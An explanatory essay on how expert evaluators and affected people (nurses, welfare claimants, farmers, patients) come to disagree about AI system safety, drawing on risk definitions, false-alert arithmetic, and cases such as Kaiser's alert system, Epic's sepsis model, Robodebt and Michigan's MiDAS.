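# When expert evaluators and affected communities disagree about whether an AI system is safe

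## Who judges whether an AI system is safe, and how they can disagree

Amsterdam built an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection reviewers approved it, but a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Police forces, hospitals and welfare offices use AI systems to match faces, rank patients and screen claims. Usually a specialist tests each system and judges whether it is safe enough for the job. The people it makes decisions about and the staff who have to act on its outputs also form judgments, and sometimes reach the opposite conclusion. One side may have made a mistake, but in many disputes the two sides mean different things by "safe."

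### What a safety verdict contains

Engineers can take a standard definition of safety from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who write product standards. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society". A safe product therefore still carries risks, but its makers have reduced them to an acceptable level. According to the guide, the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. So a tester who calls an AI system safe and a resident who calls it unsafe may agree about its risks and differ only in what they mean by "safe".

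The definition fits AI systems imperfectly. ISO/IEC count injury to health and damage to property or the environment as harm, which doesn't obviously cover a wrongful arrest or a stopped benefit payment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) use a wider list in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 AI experts to rate risks across ten areas of harm, which include unequal treatment, civil rights and privacy as well as physical harm and financial loss.

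Probability and severity also leave out who gets hurt. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that a low risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. They ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. They also warn against inferring acceptance from behaviour, since people may put up with a technology because they lack information or a realistic alternative.

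A safety verdict is the judgment that a system's risks are acceptable for a stated use. It has four parts: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, who would bear it, and whether all of that is acceptable. A verdict can also go out of date. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that now burns children because temperatures have risen.

Testing can settle some disagreements about whether a system is safe. ISO/IEC separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the estimate exceeds the tolerable level. Analysis is largely measurement. A tester can run a system on cases with known answers, count the mistakes, and break the count down by age, sex or ethnicity to see who bears them. Severity is also partly measurable. A researcher can find out how long a wrongly stopped payment stays stopped and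 how many families went into debt meanwhile. But measurement can't determine how many wrongful investigations are as bad as one undetected fraud, or how much risk is tolerable. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for ensuring that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the tolerable level to organisations, communities and regulators. Neither text defines "acceptable", as van Lier and colleagues point out.

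Safety tests often measure less than they could. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standardised tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. A benchmark's failure rate also doesn't give the likelihood of harm by itself, because that depends on how often the tested situation comes up in real use. A good score is therefore incomplete evidence about one part of a safety verdict.

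### Evaluators and affected people

A technical evaluator is a person or body that judges a system by testing, measurement or formal review. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, groups evaluators by their relationship to the system's owner: internal teams, contractors, and outsiders with no contract. Internal teams have the best access, but companies seldom publish what those teams find. One such finding became public in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found discrimination against women. An evaluator's independence can also be disputed. When the hiring-software company pymetrics promoted a study of its product as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that its employees had co-written it.

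Some evaluators criticise the systems they test, and their measurements may support an affected group's objections. For example, journalists at ProPublica acted as technical evaluators when they analysed a score that predicts reoffending and showed that it falsely marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

Affected people fall into two groups. Decision subjects are the people a system makes decisions about, such as a benefit claimant, a patient on a waiting list or a passer-by whose face a camera scans. Frontline staff are the caseworkers, nurses and police officers who must act on its outputs. Staff see many cases and learn which of the system's flags are wrong, while a decision subject usually sees one case but also sees what the flag led to. The two groups can want different things, since a tool that saves a caseworker an hour may make a claimant wait an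 extra month.

Two other groups often take part in these disputes, though they are not affected people in this sense. Campaign groups argue on behalf of decision subjects and often have more time and expertise than those subjects, but they also have their own positions. The general public pays for public systems and elects the people who buy them, but most of its members are not affected by the results.

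Decision subjects can hold different views from the general public, so a public opinion poll may not represent them. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide welfare claims one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject 5 to 30% more of them. On average, people would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. Welfare claimants were less willing to use the AI than everyone else, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale.

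That gap is modest, and both groups responded to speed and accuracy. In a British sample split about evenly between claimants and non-claimants, Dong and colleagues paid people for correctly guessing the other group's answers. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not measurably off. Knowing a claimant, or having previously claimed other benefits, made no detectable difference. Claimants were only a fifth of the American sample, so its average mostly reflects the views of people who don't face the system's decisions and who misjudge claimants' views.

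### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a city uses a tool that flags housing-benefit claims likely to contain a false statement, and a caseworker investigates every claim it flags. An evaluator has judged the tool safe, but some of the people affected call it unsafe. They could be disagreeing about any of the following.

- The facts: the evaluator reports that the tool flags one honest claimant in twenty, and the caseworkers who handle the flags believe it is one in five.
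- The measure: the evaluator points out that the tool leaves 95% of honest claimants alone, and a tenants' group points out that two flags in three are wrong.
- The acceptable level of risk: everyone expects 485 honest people to face an investigation, and the city considers this a fair price for catching 240 false claims while claimants do not.
- The right to decide: claimants dispute nothing in the evaluator's report and object that the city never asked them.

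Better evidence helps resolve some of these disagreements but not others. Saeri and colleagues found the same divide among experts they surveyed with the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. This process clears up misunderstandings, but the experts still disagreed about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who should be responsible. More data could in principle resolve their differences over vulnerability, which were "largely empirical", but not those over responsibility, which were "largely normative".

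In the housing example, the dispute about facts is empirical, while the disputes about acceptable risk and the right to decide are normative. The dispute about the measure is harder to classify, because a statistician can confirm both figures without settling which one should govern the decision. The dispute about facts also depends partly on values, because how much evidence to demand before calling a tool safe depends on how bad a mistake would be (philosophers discuss this as inductive risk).

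People can dispute who should decide whether an AI system is safe because those exposed to its risks tend not to be those who control it. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) treats the question of who gets to decide which risks are acceptable, and for whom, as central to risk regulation. It also notes that experts have biases, including some that other people don't share. This weakens the argument that experts should decide because they are neutral, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would decide better.

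### How a low error rate can go with mostly wrong flags

Simple arithmetic shows why the two figures in the dispute about the measure are compatible, although they look contradictory. The city's tool scores each claim and flags those above a chosen cut-off, the decision threshold. Suppose that 10,000 people claim and 300 of them (3%) have made a false statement. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

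| Decision threshold | True cases flagged (of 300) | True cases missed | Honest people flagged (of 9,700) | False positive rate | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 | 30 | 970 | 10% | 78% (970 of 1,240 flags) |
| Middle | 240 | 60 | 485 | 5% | 67% (485 of 725 flags) |
| High | 150 | 150 | 97 | 1% | 39% (97 of 247 flags) |

The false positive rate is the share of people the tool flags among those it should not flag. At the middle threshold, that is 485 out of 9,700, or 5%. The false alert share is the share of the tool's flags that are wrong, which is 485 out of 725, or 67%. Honest claimants outnumber the others by about 32 to 1, so even 5% of them is more people than most of the 300 others.

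An honest claimant needs the false positive rate to know how likely the tool is to flag her, while a caseworker deciding whether to believe a flag needs the false alert share. Statisticians call the false alert share the false discovery rate, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends it for large-scale screening because people who work through alerts mostly want to know what fraction of them are false.

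Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general relation. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of true cases in the whole population, and let *L* be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more readily the tool flags a true case than anyone else. Then

share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (1 / *L*))

and the false alert share is whatever is left over. At the middle threshold the tool flags 80% of true cases and 5% of the others, so *L* is 16 and a third of the flags are right. For half of them to be right at a 3% base rate, *L* would have to be about 32.

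Pollanen studies the scores that American courts use to predict which defendants the police will arrest for a violent crime before trial. Such arrests typically follow in 2 to 5% of cases, and Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. With a 3% base rate, the formula implies that 84 to 94% of high-risk flags are wrong. Recalibration, which rescales the scores to match observed frequencies, does not help because it leaves people in the same order.

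Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error but increases the other. In the table, the high threshold lowers the false alert share to 39% but lets half of the false claims through. A tester can draw up the whole table, but somebody has to choose a row, and that means deciding which errors the city will make and who will suffer them.

### Judging the behaviour of AI models

A flag on a benefit claim is right or wrong, though it may take months to find out which. Much of what a chatbot does can't be marked right or wrong in the same way. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, distinguishes tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as it should. In one alignment evaluation, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Petrova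 and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios. In one type of scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims impressive credentials, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism.

Petrova and Burden also had five people score each of 50 conversations from 1 to 5. The raters nearly agreed on clear failures, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points, but differed more on borderline cases, where it was 1.01. Vague scoring criteria may explain some of that spread, but some would probably remain under any criteria, because the quality of the behaviour depends partly on contested values. The standard example is how to answer a person in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), certified psychiatrists rated chatbot replies and disagreed most on the most serious items, such as those about suicidal thoughts. One psychiatrist found 92.2% of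 the replies inadequate at keeping proper boundaries.

A developer who wants a single score from such ratings can get it in two ways. Aggregation combines the judgments by a rule, such as an average or a majority vote. In adjudication, a body hears both sides and decides between them. Aggregation is quick and treats every rater alike, but the raters' reasons don't affect the result. If three out of five raters approve a reply, a majority vote makes it acceptable, whether the other two misread the conversation or were the only ones who had been patients. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* warns that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings produces a compromise standard of care that nobody chose. An adjudicator could ask the two dissenters for their reasons and side with them, but this takes longer and works only if both sides accept the adjudicator's right to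 decide.

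## The case for relying on technical evaluation

One view is that when a technical evaluator and the affected people disagree about a system, the evaluator's judgment should normally prevail. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system harms people is partly a matter of fact.
2. A controlled comparison between people who are subject to the system and similar people who are not detects harm better than experience does.
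3. Someone who works with a system, or is subject to it, sees cases and not rates.
4. So where the two conflict, a well-designed evaluation should outweigh impressions.

The argument applies only to the factual part of a safety verdict. It is also weaker where specialists disagree about what counts as a bad outcome, as the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did. Hospital warning systems are a favourable case for it because nurses, managers and researchers all want fewer patients to die.

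### Why impressions of risk mislead

Two American legal scholars gave the argument its best-known form. Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm, the reactions of Congress and the uncertainties of technical regulation reinforce one another, so regulators spend heavily on removing the last traces of small risks and neglect larger ones. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, shielded from political pressure, set priorities across agencies. Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), drew on psychology to explain the alarm. People judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When an outcome frightens them, they focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect.

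Both were writing mainly about the general public, but the availability heuristic can also affect a nurse who handles alerts every shift, even though she knows far more about them than a newspaper reader knows about toxic waste. She can easily recall a false alarm that wasted an hour of her time, but not a death that the system prevented, because she never saw it happen.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If that is right, the argument for relying on evaluators has to rest on their methods, since a specialist who gives an opinion without running a comparison may do no better than anyone else.

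### How to tell which expert to trust

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't assess herself. In *Experts* (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. Most people can't work out when an eclipse will happen, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was correct. A layperson who sees many such successes has reason to trust the astronomer without understanding the method.

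Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is false)

If Y repeats whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so a thousand followers like Y count for no more than X alone. On conflicts of interest, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

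Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows much more about a field than most people do and can apply that knowledge to new questions. By this definition, an experienced ward nurse is an expert on the condition of her own patients. A dispute between nurses and the developers of a warning system is therefore more like one between two experts than one between an expert and a novice, and Goldman's tests apply to both sides.

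### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital operator, runs a system called the Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 Northern California hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, a statistical model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and time already spent in hospital. The developers fitted the model to about 650,000 past hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated.

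When the estimated risk reaches 8%, the system alerts a specially trained nurse at a remote centre. Ward staff don't see the scores, because the developers wanted to spare them constant alarms. The remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start emergency treatment, transfer the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. Rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients.

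After trying the system at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced it at 19 others, one after another, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues used the staggered start to make a status quo comparison, which judges a system against the process it replaces rather than an ideal. They recalculated past scores for every patient to identify those who would have set off an alert if their hospital had had the system. The patient died within 30 days of the alert in 15.8% of the 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response, and in 20.4% of the 28,462 comparison stays. After adjusting for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and the general trend over time, the researchers estimated a 16% reduction in the risk of death (95% confidence interval, 10 to 22%).

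This result shows why, on this argument, rates should take priority over individual cases. The researchers estimated an absolute difference in mortality of 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients with an alert. Nobody at the bedside can tell which patient that was. A nurse who attended 100 such patients before the system was introduced and another 100 afterwards would expect about 20 deaths in the first group and 16 in the second. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, and it took data from almost 44,000 hospital stays to make the difference clear.

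Kaiser Permanente told KQED, in *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024), that the system saves about 500 lives a year. Escobar and colleagues estimated 520, with a confidence interval of 209 to 831. Kaiser Permanente has described this as the average number of deaths prevented each year over the three and a half years of the study. That can't be literally true, because none of the 19 hospitals had the system in the first year, and 3.8% of the 15,487 stays with a live alert is about 590 prevented deaths in total. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of how many deaths the system would prevent in a year if every hospital used it.

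The alerts also may not have caused the whole improvement. Kaiser didn't assign patients to the system at random, and it chose most hospitals' place in the rollout for practical reasons. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. They also cite an earlier, much smaller randomised trial of similar alerts, in which patients went home sooner but no fewer of them died. Kaiser itself mentions that the physicians who analysed the programme had also developed it.

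More recent evidence from another hospital group supports the same conclusion. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its New Jersey hospitals. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with a system that alerts rapid-response teams using a score called the Epic Deterioration Index. The study has a similar weakness, since some of the researchers worked for the organisation whose system they were studying.

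### What the nurses objected to

In April 2024 about 200 members of the California Nurses Association protested outside Kaiser's San Francisco medical centre, some with signs reading "Trust nurses, not AI". Michelle Gutierrez Vo, one of the union's presidents, told KQED that nurses had seen Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor raise inaccurate alarms and miss patients who were getting worse quickly. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid-response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, estimated in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from the central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to evaluate every alert. Mitchell said in *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, that following up false alerts could take close to an hour. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams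 make the decisions.

Escobar and colleagues' own figures support both complaints. At the 8% threshold, the model catches only 49% of the patients who deteriorate. If its estimates are accurate, 92 of every 100 patients right at the threshold will not deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Mitchell's estimate that half the alerts are false is, if anything, lower than the threshold would suggest. Perhaps he counts an alert as justified when it draws attention to a sick patient who would have recovered anyway.

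So the nurses can be right that many alerts are wrong even if the researchers are right that fewer patients die. A high share of false alerts is tolerable if checking an alert takes little effort and a missed patient may die. It would not be tolerable if the checks took nurses away from other patients who then died, which is what Mitchell's complaint about lost time implies. Escobar and colleagues looked for such deaths and found that mortality among ward patients who never set off an alert was 3% lower with the system than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against the system causing many deaths among other patients, but not against lost time or other harms that a death rate doesn't measure.

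National Nurses United, the California union's parent organisation, found wider discontent when it surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received over 2,300 responses. Sixty per cent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employer used software to score how ill patients are and predict the hours of nursing they will need. Of those, 69% said the scores did not match their own assessments. In workplaces with software that predicts outcomes or complications, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgment.

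These figures can't show how common the problems are among American nurses, or even among the union's members. The union's announcement gives no response rate, but the union has about 225,000 members, according to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024), so about 1% responded. Nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and the union was campaigning on the issue. When a nurse's judgment differed from a score, the survey also doesn't establish which was right. It is better evidence of what nurses object to, and much of that has little to do with whether alerts reduce deaths.

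Staffing is the clearest example. Nurses told the union that the software underrates how ill patients are, partly because it ignores work such as teaching patients and comforting families, and that hospitals then schedule too few nurses. Kaiser's mortality study doesn't refute this, since it tested a different kind of software. It partly supports the nurses' complaint, because the system Escobar and colleagues tested included dedicated rapid-response nurses as well as a model, so a hospital that bought the model and cut the nurses could not rely on their result.

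The other large complaint is about overriding alerts. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly patient with very low blood pressure whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and refused an instruction to give it. A physician then ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without extra fluid. An evaluation that found the alerts beneficial on average would not have shown that Hart was wrong, because he knew something about this patient that the protocol didn't consider. Premise 3 therefore supports using rates to decide whether a hospital should have an alert system, but not making nurses obey every alert.

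The union's demands largely reflect these complaints. OR Manager (2025) reported that by March 2025 the union had held more than 20 demonstrations and wanted protection for nurses who override AI recommendations. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as unusually critical of AI but not opposed to every use. Its leaders mainly ask for more nurses.

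### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

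Later tests gave very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, the lowest of which is worse than chance. One likely reason for the weak results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion without giving useful warning.

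In this case, frontline staff had noticed a real fault. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told Hwang that Epic's alerts flagged patients who were very unlikely to have sepsis and missed patients she was already treating as emergencies: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." Dismissing her impression because Epic's specialists had tested the model would have been a mistake.

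Epic replied, according to Scientific American, that studies in clinical settings found that the model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better. The model could have improved outcomes even if the 2021 figures are right, since an inaccurate alert may still prompt staff to treat some patients sooner. There is now good evidence that the second version performs better. Epic released it in November 2022, and each hospital trains it on its own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

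| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| False alert share, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 86 to 93% | 74 to 87% |

Version 2 did better at every site, and its AUC was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But roughly three-quarters or more of its flags were still wrong, because only about 3% of the visits involved sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital can't simply copy another's.

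Even the 60% figure is too high as a share of all sepsis cases. Because Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

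### Outcome evidence and expert status

A hospital could not have used expert status to decide which of the two systems to trust. Specialists built both, and Kaiser's developers reported an AUC of 0.82, which is within the range that Epic claimed for its first version. The number of users would not have helped either, because it did not reliably show expert agreement. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's model, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that would have bought the model whether or not it worked fails Goldman's condition, so its purchase adds no evidence beyond Epic's own claims.

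The important difference is that Escobar and colleagues compared deaths with and without the Advance Alert Monitor, a test that could have produced a result unfavorable to Kaiser. Deaths also meet Goldman's requirement for a useful track record, because a layperson can understand the result without being able to judge the model. The first version of Epic's model spread through American hospitals because of accuracy figures from its own developer, but outsiders who checked those figures found the model less accurate.

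A small test can be enough when it compares the right things. UC Davis Health began testing the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe told Scientific American that nurses had asked beforehand how it would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond, and that managers had few clear answers. During the pilot, she found the device's alerts vague. The hospital ran it alongside the existing monitors for about a year, then decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. According to Beebe, nurses spotted trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did.

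The evidence for both Kaiser's system and Epic's is incomplete. The outcome evidence for Kaiser's system comes from its developers. Wong and colleagues independently tested the accuracy of Epic's version 2, but they did not design their study to measure the system's effect on deaths. The strongest case for overruling the nurses would come from a randomised trial by outside researchers that counted deaths and the hours nurses spent on false alerts.

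## The case for giving the deciding say to the people exposed

One argument for letting affected people decide whether a system is safe is that they know things technical evaluators miss. For example, Kaiser's mortality study didn't measure how long nurses spent checking false alerts, but the nurses knew roughly how long it took. A second argument, based on consent, is that nobody may impose a serious risk on people who have no say in it, even if the estimate of the risk is right.

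The arguments from knowledge and from consent support different conclusions, though people often conflate them. Suppose an evaluator learned everything the affected people know. The argument from knowledge would then give her no further reason to defer to them, while the argument from consent would be as strong as before. So the argument from knowledge supports listening to affected people, and only the argument from consent supports giving them the deciding say.

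### What farmers and patients knew

The standard example of lay knowledge comes from sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with them. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists first said that the fallout would have no effect. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

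The farmers knew two things that the scientists had missed. The scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with different amounts of a mineral called bentonite to test whether it would reduce the caesium the sheep took in. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the comparison. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment because of this problem. The farmers also knew that they could not follow the official advice to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, because the valleys had so little grass that the flocks would strip it within days and damage the next year's breeding.

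However, the farmers did not spot the scientists' biggest mistake. The three-week forecast relied on observations of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The peaty soil of the hills doesn't bind it, so the caesium kept returning to the grass and the sheep kept eating it. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had said so to the government at the time. This part of the story supports consulting the right specialists rather than deferring to farmers.

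Wynne also thinks the farmers and scientists were each defending a social identity. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questions how much this interpretation adds. The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on this interpretation, since the farmers were right about fenced sheep whatever made them speak up.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines American AIDS activists who wanted to change how researchers tested new drugs. To get clean data, researchers excluded patients who had taken certain other medicines, and sometimes threatened to expel those who took them during a trial. The activists knew that some patients lied to get into trials and others broke the rules once they were in. Researchers had turned away Terry Sutton because he had already taken another drug for an infection that threatened his sight. He said his roommate was putting off treatment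 to remain eligible for a better trial. Rules meant to keep the data clean were making some of the data unreliable, and patients had good reason to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

The activists won broader entry rules and more freedom for patients to take other medicines during trials. Some became voting members of the federal committees that oversaw AIDS drug research. Their lay knowledge was only part of why they won. They also took up an existing dispute among specialists. The clinical researcher Alvan Feinstein had already contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones that tolerate the mess of ordinary medical practice. And they studied hard. Mark Harrington, a former film student, began by listing every word he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary.

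As some leading activists learned more, they moved back towards the strict trials they had criticised, because they wanted firm evidence about drugs whose benefits were still in doubt. Other activists accused them of losing touch with patients. It had never been clear whom the activists represented. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." An agency that wants to learn what affected people know faces the same difficulty, because the people who come to its meetings may not be typical.

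### When listeners discount a speaker

Affected people may have relevant knowledge and still not be believed. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the wrong a listener does by giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In her example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her boyfriend. The boyfriend's father dismisses her, saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He fails to learn the truth, and he wrongs her as someone capable of knowing it.

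Epstein recorded a milder case. Brenda Lein, an AIDS activist with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, said researchers who saw her walk in assumed she knew nothing. They began to take her seriously once she showed she understood the science. Listeners can check for this prejudice by asking whether they would believe the same claim, on the same evidence, from someone else.

Not every disbelieved speaker suffers testimonial injustice. Fricker accepts that listeners have to rely on generalisations about who is likely to know what, and that some of these are sound. It is unclear whether the Cumbrian farmers suffered this injustice. According to Wynne, the scientists failed to recognise the farmers' expertise because nobody had written it down in a standard form, which could be prejudice against farmers or just a narrow idea of evidence. The remedy for testimonial injustice is to give a speaker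 the credibility she deserves, which for Marge meant having the police look into her suspicion, not deciding the verdict herself.

Welfare claimants are especially exposed to this problem when a system accuses them of fraud, because the accusation itself gives officials a reason to doubt their denials.

### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain the difference, which often required payslips that were years old, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and live on benefits and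 truthfully report no income for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, so she would appear to owe money.

In *The Digital Welfare State*, a study of welfare in Rotterdam, Kersing writes that more than half a million Australians were wrongly told to repay benefits. The Federal Court of Australia put the number lower when it approved a settlement in 2021, at about 433,000 people with unlawful debts totalling at least A$1.76 billion.

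Specialists gave the first warning. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Recipients began to protest in large numbers around the end of 2016. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on these debts, told the head of her department that the scheme was treating people unfairly. That March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept relying on averages until November 2019.

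Robodebt had received very little technical assessment. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether the department had modelled how many debts it was likely to overstate, and it had not. An evaluator could have checked a sample of debts against payslips from employers and counted the errors. Robodebt therefore mainly shows a lack of evaluation rather than a failure of expert judgment. The experts who examined its legal basis in 2014 agreed with the people who later complained.

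The Ombudsman's review is a better example of the argument from knowledge. After examining the system's rules, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. Recipients with irregular work knew the problem was that this information didn't show when they had earned the money.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire about them, often to an online account they no longer used. If a claimant didn't answer in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. Claimants and their lawyers objected, and in April 2015 a group of them sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later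 that year.

In 2017 the agency finished reviewing its past decisions. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the system had made alone, about 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and about 44% of those were wrong. The agency published these figures only after it had accused tens of thousands of innocent people. Michigan is another case of missing evaluation, because with 85% of the automated findings wrong, checking 50 of them would have been enough to reveal a serious fault.

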